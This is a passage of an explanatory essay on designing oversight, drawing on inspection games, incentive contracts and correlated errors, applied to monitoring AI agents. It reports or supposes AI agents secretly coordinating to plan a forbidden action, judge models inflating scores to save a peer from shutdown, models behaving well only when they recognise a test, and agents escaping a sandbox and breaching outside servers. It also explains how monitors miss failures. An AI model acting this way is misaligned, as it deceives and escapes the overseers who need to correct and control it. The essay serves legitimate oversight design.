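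This approach also assumes that the team's designers know what the agents can do and whom they can reach. Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 copies of the agent that can all write to the same storage folder, but the designers believe the copies are isolated from one another. Within a week, the copies have exchanged 50,000 messages through the folder, and some are using it to plan an action that none of them is allowed to take.

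Someone who reads one agent's record at a time can easily miss a group forming, because each agent's part may look harmless, as Alice's and Carol's messages did to their separate monitors. An observer has to look at the traffic between agents to see the group. If the agents are supposed to be isolated, even a single message between them ought to raise an alarm. A program can easily check for such messages without understanding what they say.

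Understanding the messages takes much longer. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 139 hours, or three and a half working weeks, to read all 50,000. Another AI model could read them all within hours and pick out the suspicious ones for a person to check. The person would then be relying on the model not to have missed any, and if the model resembles the agents, it may overlook the same things they do.

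She could also read a random sample herself, before she sees what the model has picked out. If one message in a hundred mentions the plan, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and takes her 50 minutes to read. But she can do this only if she knows the folder is in use, and somebody who has been told the agents are isolated has little reason to look.

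## Giving observers a reason to look and to report

Someone who could catch the agents' plot by reading a sample of their messages also needs a reason to spend 50 minutes doing so, since the messages are nearly always harmless. If she finds something, she needs a reason to report it to people who may not want to hear it. Economists have mostly studied these problems through pay and penalties, and psychologists through status, fear and trust.

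### The inspection game

Suppose a pharmacy technician must count every batch of controlled drugs twice, and a pharmacist can check whether he did. He gains 1 by skipping the second count if nobody notices, and loses 9 if she catches him. She loses 1 in time and effort if she checks, and 50 if she doesn't catch a skipped count, because drugs may go missing while she is responsible for them. Each decides without knowing what the other will do.

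| Pharmacist's payoff, technician's payoff | He counts twice | He skips the second count |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | −1, 0 | −1, −9 |
| She doesn't check | 0, 0 | −50, +1 |

This is an inspection game, a model that economists also apply to arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If she always checked, he would never skip, so her checks would be wasted and she would stop. He would then start skipping, which would give her a reason to check again.

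In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both are unpredictable. If she checks with probability p, skipping earns him (1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p on average. This is zero when p is 0.1, so he then has no reason to prefer either choice. If he skips with probability q, leaving a batch unchecked costs her 50q on average, which equals the cost of a check when q is 0.02. She checks 10% of the batches, and he skips the second count on 2%. In 1,000 batches, he skips 20 counts on average, and she catches 2 of them.

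Some violations remain, because without them she would have no reason to check. Heavier penalties don't reduce them. If getting caught lowered his payoff by 19 instead of 9, she would need to check only 5% of the batches to keep him indifferent, but he would still skip 2%, since that rate depends on her payoffs, not his. Kirstein reaches a similar conclusion in a model of doping in sport, where harsher punishment doesn't make athletes more likely to comply. Making checks easier does reduce violations. If a check lowered her payoff by 0.5, he would skip only 1%.

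People don't calculate this finely. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether earlier inspections had found them complying. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted. A hospital therefore shouldn't expect behaviour to change abruptly when its inspection rate passes 10%, and would be wise to inspect somewhat more often than that.

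### Binding oneself to inspect

The pharmacist does much better if she can commit to a checking rate in advance. Suppose she announces that she will check 11% of the batches, chosen at random, which is one more per hundred than before, and the technician believes her. Skipping the second count now loses him 0.1 on average, so he always counts twice. Her average loss per batch falls from 1 to 0.11, because the checks are now her only loss.

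von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits this idea to Maschler (1966) and calls it inspector leadership. The difficulty is keeping the promise. Once the technician always counts twice, every check finds nothing, and the pharmacist is tempted to skip today's. If he suspects that she does, the old problem returns. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector use a roulette wheel or some other random device whose odds the other side can verify. In the pharmacy, a program could select 11% of the batches and keep them locked until she has recorded a check. She could still record a check that she never made, which is a separate problem.

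A fixed number of inspections creates another weakness if the other side can count them. Suppose an auditor can visit the pharmacy on only one of the next three nights, and a thief could take a box of morphine on any of them, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9. If the auditor is equally likely to pick each night, the thief can wait until the visit is over and then steal safely. He can do this whenever the visit falls on the first or second night, which happens two times in three.

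By von Stengel's formula, the auditor should visit on the first or second night with probability 1/12 each, and on the third with probability 10/12. Keeping the visit in reserve deters theft better than using it early, because a thief who waits until after the visit to steal gets a safe night only one time in six, and stealing before the visit would earn him no more on average.

Dropping the fixed number of visits would be better still. If the auditor draws lots every night with an 11% chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, stealing is never worthwhile. This takes an average of one visit every nine nights, a third as many as before. The auditor only has to be available to make more than one visit in three nights, which would be needed about 3% of the time. An organisation that gives its inspectors a strict quota may therefore spend more on inspections and deter less.

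### Why sharing the result is not enough

Giving everyone a share in the team's success may not be enough to avoid inspections, because each member bears the full burden of her own effort but receives only part of what it produces.

Suppose four people share a safety bonus equally. If one of them spends another hour checking her colleagues' work, the bonus grows by 100, but she would need 40 to make up for the effort. Her share of the increase is only 25, so she doesn't do it, and the team misses a net gain of 60. Social loafing in pairs of observers may partly reflect this incentive.

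Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that the problem arises however the team divides its output, not just when shares are equal. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the setting as one in which members can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort. For a member to make the efficient amount of effort, she must gain the full value of whatever her last bit of effort adds. If output rises by £1, she must receive £1. The same is true of every other member, so a team of four would have to pay out £4 for every extra £1 it produced, but it has only that £1 to divide.

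Holmstrom's remedy is a group penalty run by an outsider, whom economists call the principal. If four people working properly would produce 1,000, the principal pays them 250 each when output reaches 1,000 and nothing when it falls short. Someone who saves herself 40 by slacking now loses 250. The principal has to keep the forfeited money, because the penalty would not work if the team could share it out afterwards.

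Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that this remedy doesn't generally work for people who dislike risk. Rasmusen's alternative, a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one when output is low, works in more cases than any other contract that pays out exactly what the team produces, but a hospital probably wouldn't adopt it. Both contracts also need an output that everyone can verify. A monitoring team's output is often a report that nothing was wrong, which may mean that all was well or that nobody looked.

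An older proposal is to have a specialist do the monitoring. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) asked who would have a reason to monitor a team whose members' contributions are hard to separate. They answered that the monitor should keep what is left after everyone else has been paid. She then gains from detecting slackers, so nobody has to monitor her.

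This gives an owner a reason to look, but not to report honestly. If she pays a worker's wage herself and the wage depends on her report, she saves money by claiming that he shirked. She may also overlook failures that hurt only outsiders, such as patients who never learn that they received the wrong dose.

Sharing the gains can still change how colleagues treat one another. *Effects of Individual and Team Monitoring on Employee Performance* (Welbourne, 1996) studied a firm where some employees were on gainsharing, a bonus plan tied to the results of a whole plant or department, and others received merit pay based on individual appraisals. In teams whose members often corrected or encouraged one another, employees performed better under gainsharing and worse under merit pay. Welbourne suggests that colleagues without a common goal may push each other towards their own ends and contradict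 the supervisor. The study covers only one firm, and the appraisal scores it used are a rough measure of performance.

The bonus also has to seem fair. Welbourne cites earlier research with Balkin and Gomez-Mejia in which, after gainsharing began, mutual monitoring rose in groups that thought the plan was fair but fell in groups that thought it was unfair.

### Who monitors the monitor

If the pharmacist checks the technician, somebody may have to check that she does so, and then somebody has to check that person. Adding inspectors lengthens this chain without ending it. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for her own monitoring, even when it takes effort and only she knows what she observed.

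The working paper, Rahman (2010), begins with an example set in a restaurant. Ann is too busy to compare the till with the bills every night, so she hires Bob to do it. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to look. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he can't be sure of being paid unless he checks.

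To apply the same contract in the pharmacy, the hospital would secretly ask the technician to skip the second count on one batch in ten. If a check takes effort that the pharmacist values at 1 unit of pay, the hospital would pay her 10 units for correctly reporting a skipped count that it requested, and 1.11 units for correctly reporting a proper count.

- If she checks, she earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2 on average, which leaves 1 after the effort.
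- If she doesn't check and always reports a proper count, she earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1.
- If she doesn't check and always reports a skipped count, she earns 0.1 × 10 = 1.

She breaks even, so paying her slightly more makes checking her best choice. Her reports are then reliable enough to base the technician's pay on, and he has a reason to count whenever the hospital hasn't asked him to skip the count.

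Rahman then shows why the chain of monitors can stop. If departing from her instructions would change what the pharmacist reports in some situation, the hospital can occasionally set up that situation and pay her according to her answer. Otherwise, her reports are as informative as before. For example, weighing the tablets instead of counting them is just as good a check if it gives the same reports in every case. She might then find a shortcut for the weighing, but the same reasoning applies to that, and because there are only finitely many things she could do, the shortcuts must run out.

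The result depends on several conditions, some of which are hard to meet in a hospital.

The pharmacist must not find out which skips the hospital requested. The technician could tell her, and then both could put in less effort. Rahman acknowledges that the contract does not prevent such collusion. The two may choose not to talk, but people who have worked the same shift for years probably will.

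The reward for reporting a test must be larger when tests are rarer. If the hospital requests a skip only once in 100 batches, the reward for reporting it must be at least 100 times the cost of a check. Otherwise the pharmacist would do better by always reporting a proper count without checking.

The tests are lapses, and some of them would be dangerous. Rahman suggests asking the worker to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. But then the pharmacist might look only at his socks. A harmless test is useful only if passing it requires her to look at what she is supposed to monitor.

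The hospital can't eliminate the lapses either. If the technician always counted properly, the pharmacist could report a proper count every time without looking, and the technician would then have no reason to count. Rahman's contract can bring the rate of lapses as close to zero as the hospital can afford, but not to zero. Lapses were also unavoidable in the inspection game until the pharmacist committed herself to checking, which helped because somebody could verify that she had checked.

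Rahman points out that versions of the contract are common. Police in New York and Oakland dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. US government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the guards. On Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, workers who judge the quality of images occasionally get an image whose quality is already known. The purpose of such tests here is to make looking worthwhile, though they can also measure how much an observer misses.

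### What it costs to speak up

An observer who has seen a failure may be worse off for reporting it, especially if the person at fault is her superior. Specialists in aviation and medicine call the difference in status between two colleagues an authority gradient. A steeper gradient makes it harder for the junior colleague to object.

Berman's cockpit counts couldn't show whether first officers noticed fewer errors than captains or kept quiet about more of them. An experiment can better separate failing to notice from failing to report. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, randomly assigned 55 medical students to assist at a simulated operation with a surgeon who either encouraged or discouraged speaking up. The surgeon then made a deliberate mistake, and 23 of the 28 encouraged students (82%) spoke up, compared with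 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30%).

Random assignment means the groups should have been about equally able to recognise the mistake, so most of the gap probably reflects willingness to speak. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be a large effect for a change in the surgeon's manner. But the students had only just met him, and there was no real patient. A nurse who has worked with a bad-tempered surgeon for ten years may not believe him when he suddenly invites criticism.

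If she won't tell the surgeon, she may tell somebody else in confidence. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which supplied the pilots' reports described earlier, removes names before it releases anything. Pilots also have a reason to report their own mistakes, because the US aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The regulator gives up some punishments and learns about errors that it would probably never have discovered otherwise.

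Removing the reporter's name gives little protection when only two people were in the room. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study this problem in the setting of corruption, where the wrongdoer can credibly threaten to retaliate against anyone likely to have reported him. If the authorities investigate after every report and never otherwise, the wrongdoer can infer from an investigation that somebody reported him, so a more prompt response makes witnesses easier to intimidate.

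One way round this is to investigate sometimes without a report. Suppose nurses report a surgeon in 5% of months, and the hospital investigates after every report and also in a random 20% of the other months. Then 5 in every 24 investigations follow a report, so a surgeon under investigation can't conclude that a nurse has reported him. The drawback is that the hospital has to carry out about four times as many unprompted investigations as prompted ones. It also has to treat the unprompted ones as seriously as the others, or the surgeon will be able to tell them apart.

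### When trust replaces checking

People who like and trust their colleagues are less afraid, but they may also see less reason to look. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Langfred, 2004) studied 71 self-managing teams of business students, which had no supervisor and divided up the work themselves. In teams with more trust, members monitored each other less. This hurt performance most when members also had a lot of individual autonomy, meaning that they worked largely on their own and made their own decisions.

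The combination of trust and working alone matters because people who work alone have to go and look for each other's mistakes, and they don't look if they trust each other. People who work side by side notice some mistakes without trying. The study is correlational, so something else about these teams could have lowered both monitoring and performance.

The finding appears to contradict De Jong and Elfring, who found that trust went with more monitoring in established teams. Perhaps trust makes people less inclined to check for slacking but more willing to watch for a colleague who might need help, and the two studies measured different mixtures of these. Either way, a designer shouldn't let checking depend on suspicion. If the pharmacy's program selects batches at random, the pharmacist can check a technician she trusts completely without implying that she doubts him.

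### Whether AI models need a reason

An AI model has no salary, career or ten-year acquaintance with a surgeon. Its behaviour as a monitor depends mainly on its training and instructions, so some of these results apply to it better than others.

Commitment is easier, because a program will keep selecting 11% of the actions for review even if the reviews never find anything. The person tempted to skip reviews is now whoever pays for the computing, who can lower the rate with one change to a settings file, so it would be sensible to let other people see that setting. Keeping the schedule unpredictable may be harder, because an agent with access to the log can count reviews far more reliably than a thief can count an auditor's visits.

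Fining a model after it has missed something has no effect unless the result feeds into later training. During training, though, developers can use something close to Rahman's contract. They insert faults into another model's work and reward the monitor when its report matches what they inserted. The monitor has no wage to bargain over, and it doesn't matter how large the payments look. But real faults may look different from the inserted ones, so a monitor could become very good at finding the kind of error its developers know how to plant and still miss real ones.

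Training can also discourage reports unintentionally. If people give higher ratings to an assistant that agrees with them and keeps the work moving, training on those ratings may produce a monitor that approves too much. The result resembles a junior doctor staying silent about a problem, but reassuring the model that it won't be punished may not change its behaviour, and developers would have to change what they reward.

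Tests suggest that models often report other models' faults when asked directly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one model check another's written reasoning for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor flagged most of the cheating, even though it was the weaker model.

Other tests give less reason for confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that tended to share their mistakes, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. This favouritism can occur without any motive, because a judge that shares a misconception will mark the wrong answer as right.

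A judge's scores can also depend on what will happen to the model it is judging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) asked models to assess another AI agent's work when a low score would get that agent shut down. Some models gave higher scores than the work deserved. The tests don't establish why. The models may have been imitating loyalty from the human writing in their training data, or avoiding harm to the agent as they would to a person. In either case, the hospital would get an unreliable report from a monitor that could have given an accurate one.

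A designer can easily check for this. The hospital gives the monitor the same piece of work in two separate sessions, once with a note that a poor result will retire the agent responsible and once without. If the scores differ by more than they do between two identical requests, the consequences are influencing the assessment. The hospital can then leave the consequences and the agent's name out of the request. This is much easier with a model than with people, because a nurse can't forget whose work she is looking at, while a new session of the model starts with only what the hospital puts into it. It works less well if the monitor keeps notes from one session to the next, or has enough access to the hospital's files to find out what its scores are for.

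## Measuring what the observers miss together

The hospital also needs to know how many failures get past all of its observers. It can test each observer alone and multiply their miss rates only if their misses are independent. For example, suppose the pharmacist and a checking program each miss 10% of the software agent's wrong orders. Then 1% get past both only if the pharmacist is no more likely than usual to miss an order that the program has missed.

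### Two observers who each miss one in ten

Observers often do tend to miss the same cases, and a short formula shows how much these correlated misses matter. Give each observer a score of 1 for every wrong order it misses and 0 for every one it catches. If each misses a share q of the orders, each has an average score of q, and the variance of its scores, a measure of their spread, is q(1 − q). The product of the two scores is 1 only when both observers miss the order, so the average product is the share that both miss, J. The correlation, ρ, is the average product minus the product of the averages, divided by the variance:

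ρ = (J − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Solving for J gives

J = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each observer misses 10% of the wrong orders (q = 0.1) and their misses are uncorrelated, both observers miss the same wrong order 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

| Each observer misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.3 | Both miss, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
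| 25% | 6.3% | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 0.60% |

Assuming that observers miss things independently underestimates their joint misses by a larger factor as the observers get better. A correlation of 0.3 between two observers' misses roughly doubles the joint misses when each observer misses 25%, but multiplies them by about 30 when each misses 1%.

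The formula also applies when people make less effort because they have a partner, as they did in the simulated chemical plant. Suppose each observer would miss 10% alone but misses 25% when paired. With a correlation of 0.3, the pair would miss 11.9%, so the hospital would do better with one attentive observer. Even with no correlation, the pair would miss 6.3%, a small improvement for the cost of a second salary.

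### Why some cases defeat everyone

Two observers who have never met can still miss the same cases. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs written separately to do the same job. Their key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, was that some demands on a program are more difficult than others.

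In terms of monitoring, let θ be the probability that an observer misses a particular case. Easy cases have a low θ and hard ones a high θ. If two observers work independently on each case, they both miss it with probability θ². Averaging over all the cases gives

J = average of θ² = q² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, the observers' misses are correlated even though neither influences the other.

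For example, suppose 27% of the agent's wrong orders are hard to spot. Each observer misses 37% of the hard ones and none of the others, so each misses 10% overall. Both miss 0.27 × 0.37² = 3.7% of the wrong orders, the same as with a correlation of 0.3. Putting the observers in separate rooms would not help, because they already work independently.

It would help to find observers who struggle with different cases. Suppose half the wrong orders have an odd dose and half have a subtle clash between two medicines. The pharmacist misses 2% of the odd doses and 18% of the clashes, and the program does the reverse. Each still misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each type of error, both miss only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of the wrong orders, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all wrong orders.

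Training can reduce this advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If the hospital trains both observers on the same 500 past errors, each should improve, but a growing share of the errors they still miss may be ones that were not among the 500.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

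N-version programming relies on the idea that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers have several teams each write a version of the same program, and the versions vote on each answer. If their failures are independent, three mediocre versions can form a system much more reliable than any one of them.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption. They asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily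 tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. The correlation between failures that explains the excess was small, roughly 0.02 if one treats the programs as equally reliable.

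Some of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in mathematics. A program could decide whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds its numbers. Comparing cosines made two or more programs fail together on only eight occasions, so programs that share a fault don't always fail together.

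A common background doesn't seem to explain the overlap. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, and the program by the student with the most relevant professional experience shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

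The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method objected anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of misdescribing the work.

### Language models that share mistakes

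Cost used to limit this approach, since three versions were about three times as expensive as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Asking several models to check an answer is also cheap, but whether it helps depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

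Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap using two public collections of multiple-choice results and their own test on job applications. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, among the questions both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
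| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A designer who buys from two suppliers may therefore get much less variety than they expect.

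These percentages are not values of ρ, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They matter most when one model marks another's answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The judge gets 200 wrong, including 150 of the agent's 300. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the judge marks 90 wrong answers as right. It also marks 50 right answers as wrong because it got those questions wrong itself. It therefore counts 740 of the agent's answers as correct instead of 700, and misses 30% of the agent's errors.

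Kim and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues used a different similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Both studies date from 2025, and models have become much more accurate since then. If the pattern still holds, current models overlap even more. But answering multiple-choice questions differs from monitoring, which may involve searching a long record of actions for something suspicious. The hospital would do best to measure the overlap between its own two models on its own kind of errors.

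A team that measures how often two models miss the same errors might prefer a weaker second model. Suppose the first model misses 10% of wrong orders. If the second also misses 10%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, 6.4% of wrong orders would go undetected. If the second misses 20% but the correlation is 0.1, only 3.2% would go undetected, so choosing the second model by its individual score would give the worse pair.

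### How many alarms are real

False alarms need to be measured as well as misses, because somebody has to deal with them. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 contains a real failure, and a monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other runs. In 100,000 runs, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the false ones take 333 hours.

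A second monitor with the same error rates can reduce the misses or the false alarms, depending on how the hospital combines the two.

| Rule, over 100,000 runs | Failures missed, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Either may raise the alarm, ρ = 0 | 0.25 | 3,956 | 2.5% |
| Either may raise the alarm, ρ = 0.3 | 1.7 | 3,369 | 2.8% |
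| Both must agree, ρ = 0 | 9.8 | 40 | 69% |
| Both must agree, ρ = 0.3 | 8.3 | 627 | 13% |

Correlation between the two monitors' errors reduces the benefit of having both, whichever alarm rule the hospital uses. If either monitor can raise the alarm, the hospital still misses any event that both miss. If both must agree, it still gets the false alarms they share, which are about 16 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

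Letting either observer raise the alarm makes sense where a false alarm does little harm. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results. A wrong red light delays a train, which is much better than a wrong green one.

OpenAI uses a mixture of the two rules to monitor its own AI agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), small programs first scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads what they flag, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer finds suspicious. When OpenAI trains its leading models or uses Codex, its coding tool, internally, monitoring starts with the reviewer because the first scan is so sensitive.

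A sequence like this saves money because the expensive layers process only a fraction of the traffic. But every layer has to pass on a real failure before anybody hears of it. If three layers each pass on 95% of the real failures they receive, the person at the end hears of about 86% of them.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what the first scan passes as harmless. This is a sensible way to look for misses, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. In the example above, the monitor missed 5 failures in 100,000 runs. A 5% sample of the runs it passed would contain none of the five about 77% of the time, so finding no failures in the sample is weak evidence that the monitor missed none, unless the traffic is much larger.

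The monitoring takes computing power even before anyone responds to an alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that it adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When an alarm suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule deals well with uncertainty, but with 20 false alarms for every real one, the pauses would soon become a reason to make the monitors less sensitive.

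### Setting the thresholds together

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Choosing the best threshold for each monitor separately can produce a pair of thresholds that work badly together.

Suppose each monitor has two settings. On the sensitive setting it misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal runs. On the strict setting it misses 20% and raises a false alarm on 1%. There are 1,000 normal runs for every failure, and a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms. If either monitor may raise the alarm and their errors are independent, the average costs per failure, counted in false alarms, are:

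| Arrangement | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, sensitive | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| One monitor, strict | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Two monitors, both sensitive | 2.5 | 190 | 192.5 |
| Two monitors, one of each | 10 | 109 | 119 |
| Two monitors, both strict | 40 | 20 | 60 |

A monitor on its own should be sensitive. Two teams that each worked this out for their own monitor would build a pair that costs 192.5, more than a single monitor. Setting both monitors to strict cuts the total to 60. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the strict pair is still best, but its cost rises to about 105.

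*Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) treats the choice of decision rules as a team problem, in which the best rule for each sensor depends on the other's rule. Even two identical sensors should sometimes have different thresholds. If the sensors' errors are correlated in each state of the world, no known method solves every large case of the general problem in a reasonable time. But for two monitors with a few settings each, a designer can try every combination on recorded cases.

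A monitor with a strict threshold misses more but gives fewer false alarms in return. The relaxed observer from the start of the section also misses more, because somebody else is watching, but without any reduction in false alarms.

### Planting failures

All of these calculations require miss rates, and the most direct way to measure them is to plant failures. A hospital can also use the false orders that help keep a pharmacist alert for this, if it counts how many she and the program miss.

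Even if the observers miss none of 300 planted failures, their true miss rate may be above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in 300 planted failures is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when m is about 1%, so with 95% confidence the miss rate is no more than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of planted failures. To lower it to 0.1%, the hospital would need 3,000 planted failures with no misses.

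Planting the same failures for both observers is also a direct way to measure their joint misses. Suppose the pharmacist and the program each miss 30 of 300 planted failures, and 11 of those are missed by both. The joint miss rate is 3.7%, although with so few shared misses the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 6%.

Testing cannot practically confirm very low rates of joint misses. If two observers each miss one failure in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same failure once in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million planted failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also find the subjective arguments for the assumption too weak to justify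 it. Anyone who claims such a low rate for a pair of monitors has probably calculated it by multiplying their individual miss rates.

The other weakness, shared with faults inserted to train a monitor, is that the result applies only to failures like the planted ones. OpenAI tries to get round this by having teams of its strongest models attempt to escape from their isolated test environments (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An attacker that looks for gaps should find more than a fixed list covers, but it will still miss those it doesn't think of.

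AI systems can also notice that they are being tested. If a model behaves well whenever a planted opportunity looks artificial, its monitors will face only its clumsy attempts and will look better than they are. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes proposals from OpenAI that therefore recommend tracking how often models recognise a test and halting when they do so too often.

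### Counting what two observers both found

A team can also estimate its misses from real failures, without planting any. Suppose the pharmacist and the program separately check the same month of orders. She finds 40 wrong orders and the program finds 30, 24 of which she also found. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 wrong orders.

The program found 24 of her 40, or 60%. If it is equally likely to find any wrong order, its 30 are 60% of the total, so the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together they found 46, which leaves 4 that neither found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

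The estimate assumes that the two observers' misses are independent. If some wrong orders are easy for both to catch, those orders increase the overlap and make the pair look more thorough than they are. The estimate of unseen orders is then too low, which is the more dangerous error. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the same counts of 40, 30 and 24 would fit a total of 61 wrong orders, with 15 unseen by either observer. The correlation cannot be calculated from these three counts, because that would require knowing how many orders both missed.

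It is therefore safer to treat the 4 as a minimum. If the overlap suggests that many failures remain unseen, there are probably even more, but a low estimate is only weak evidence that few remain. Failures that look like normal work from both viewpoints don't affect the counts, so the estimate would still be 4 even if there were 1,000 of them.

A third observer with a different view can partly check the estimate. If the hospital asks nurses to report every wrong medicine that reaches a ward, and they report 9 in a month when the estimate was 4, either the first two observers' misses are correlated or some errors are invisible to both.

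### Replaying an incident

Testing monitors on past incidents avoids the problem of artificial failures, because the failures really happened. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its expanded monitoring switched on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face.

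This result is useful but weaker than it looks. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so it could have tailored them to the events in the replay. The company ran the test itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, notes that no independent validation has appeared. A replay also can't show how the agents would have reacted if the staff had intervened.

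An incident in September is better evidence, because the monitors were running at the time. A model in training used a flaw in the network's address system to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But this is one success, and an escape that no monitor detected would not be in the report.

The most valuable finding from an incident may be a gap that no test of the monitors would reveal. Diario TI reports that the July escape began in internal evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour. Even a monitor that misses only 1% of failures catches none where it isn't running. Reviewers should therefore check whether any monitoring was in place before assessing how well it worked.

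### Putting the result in writing

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power bring such evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems could use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

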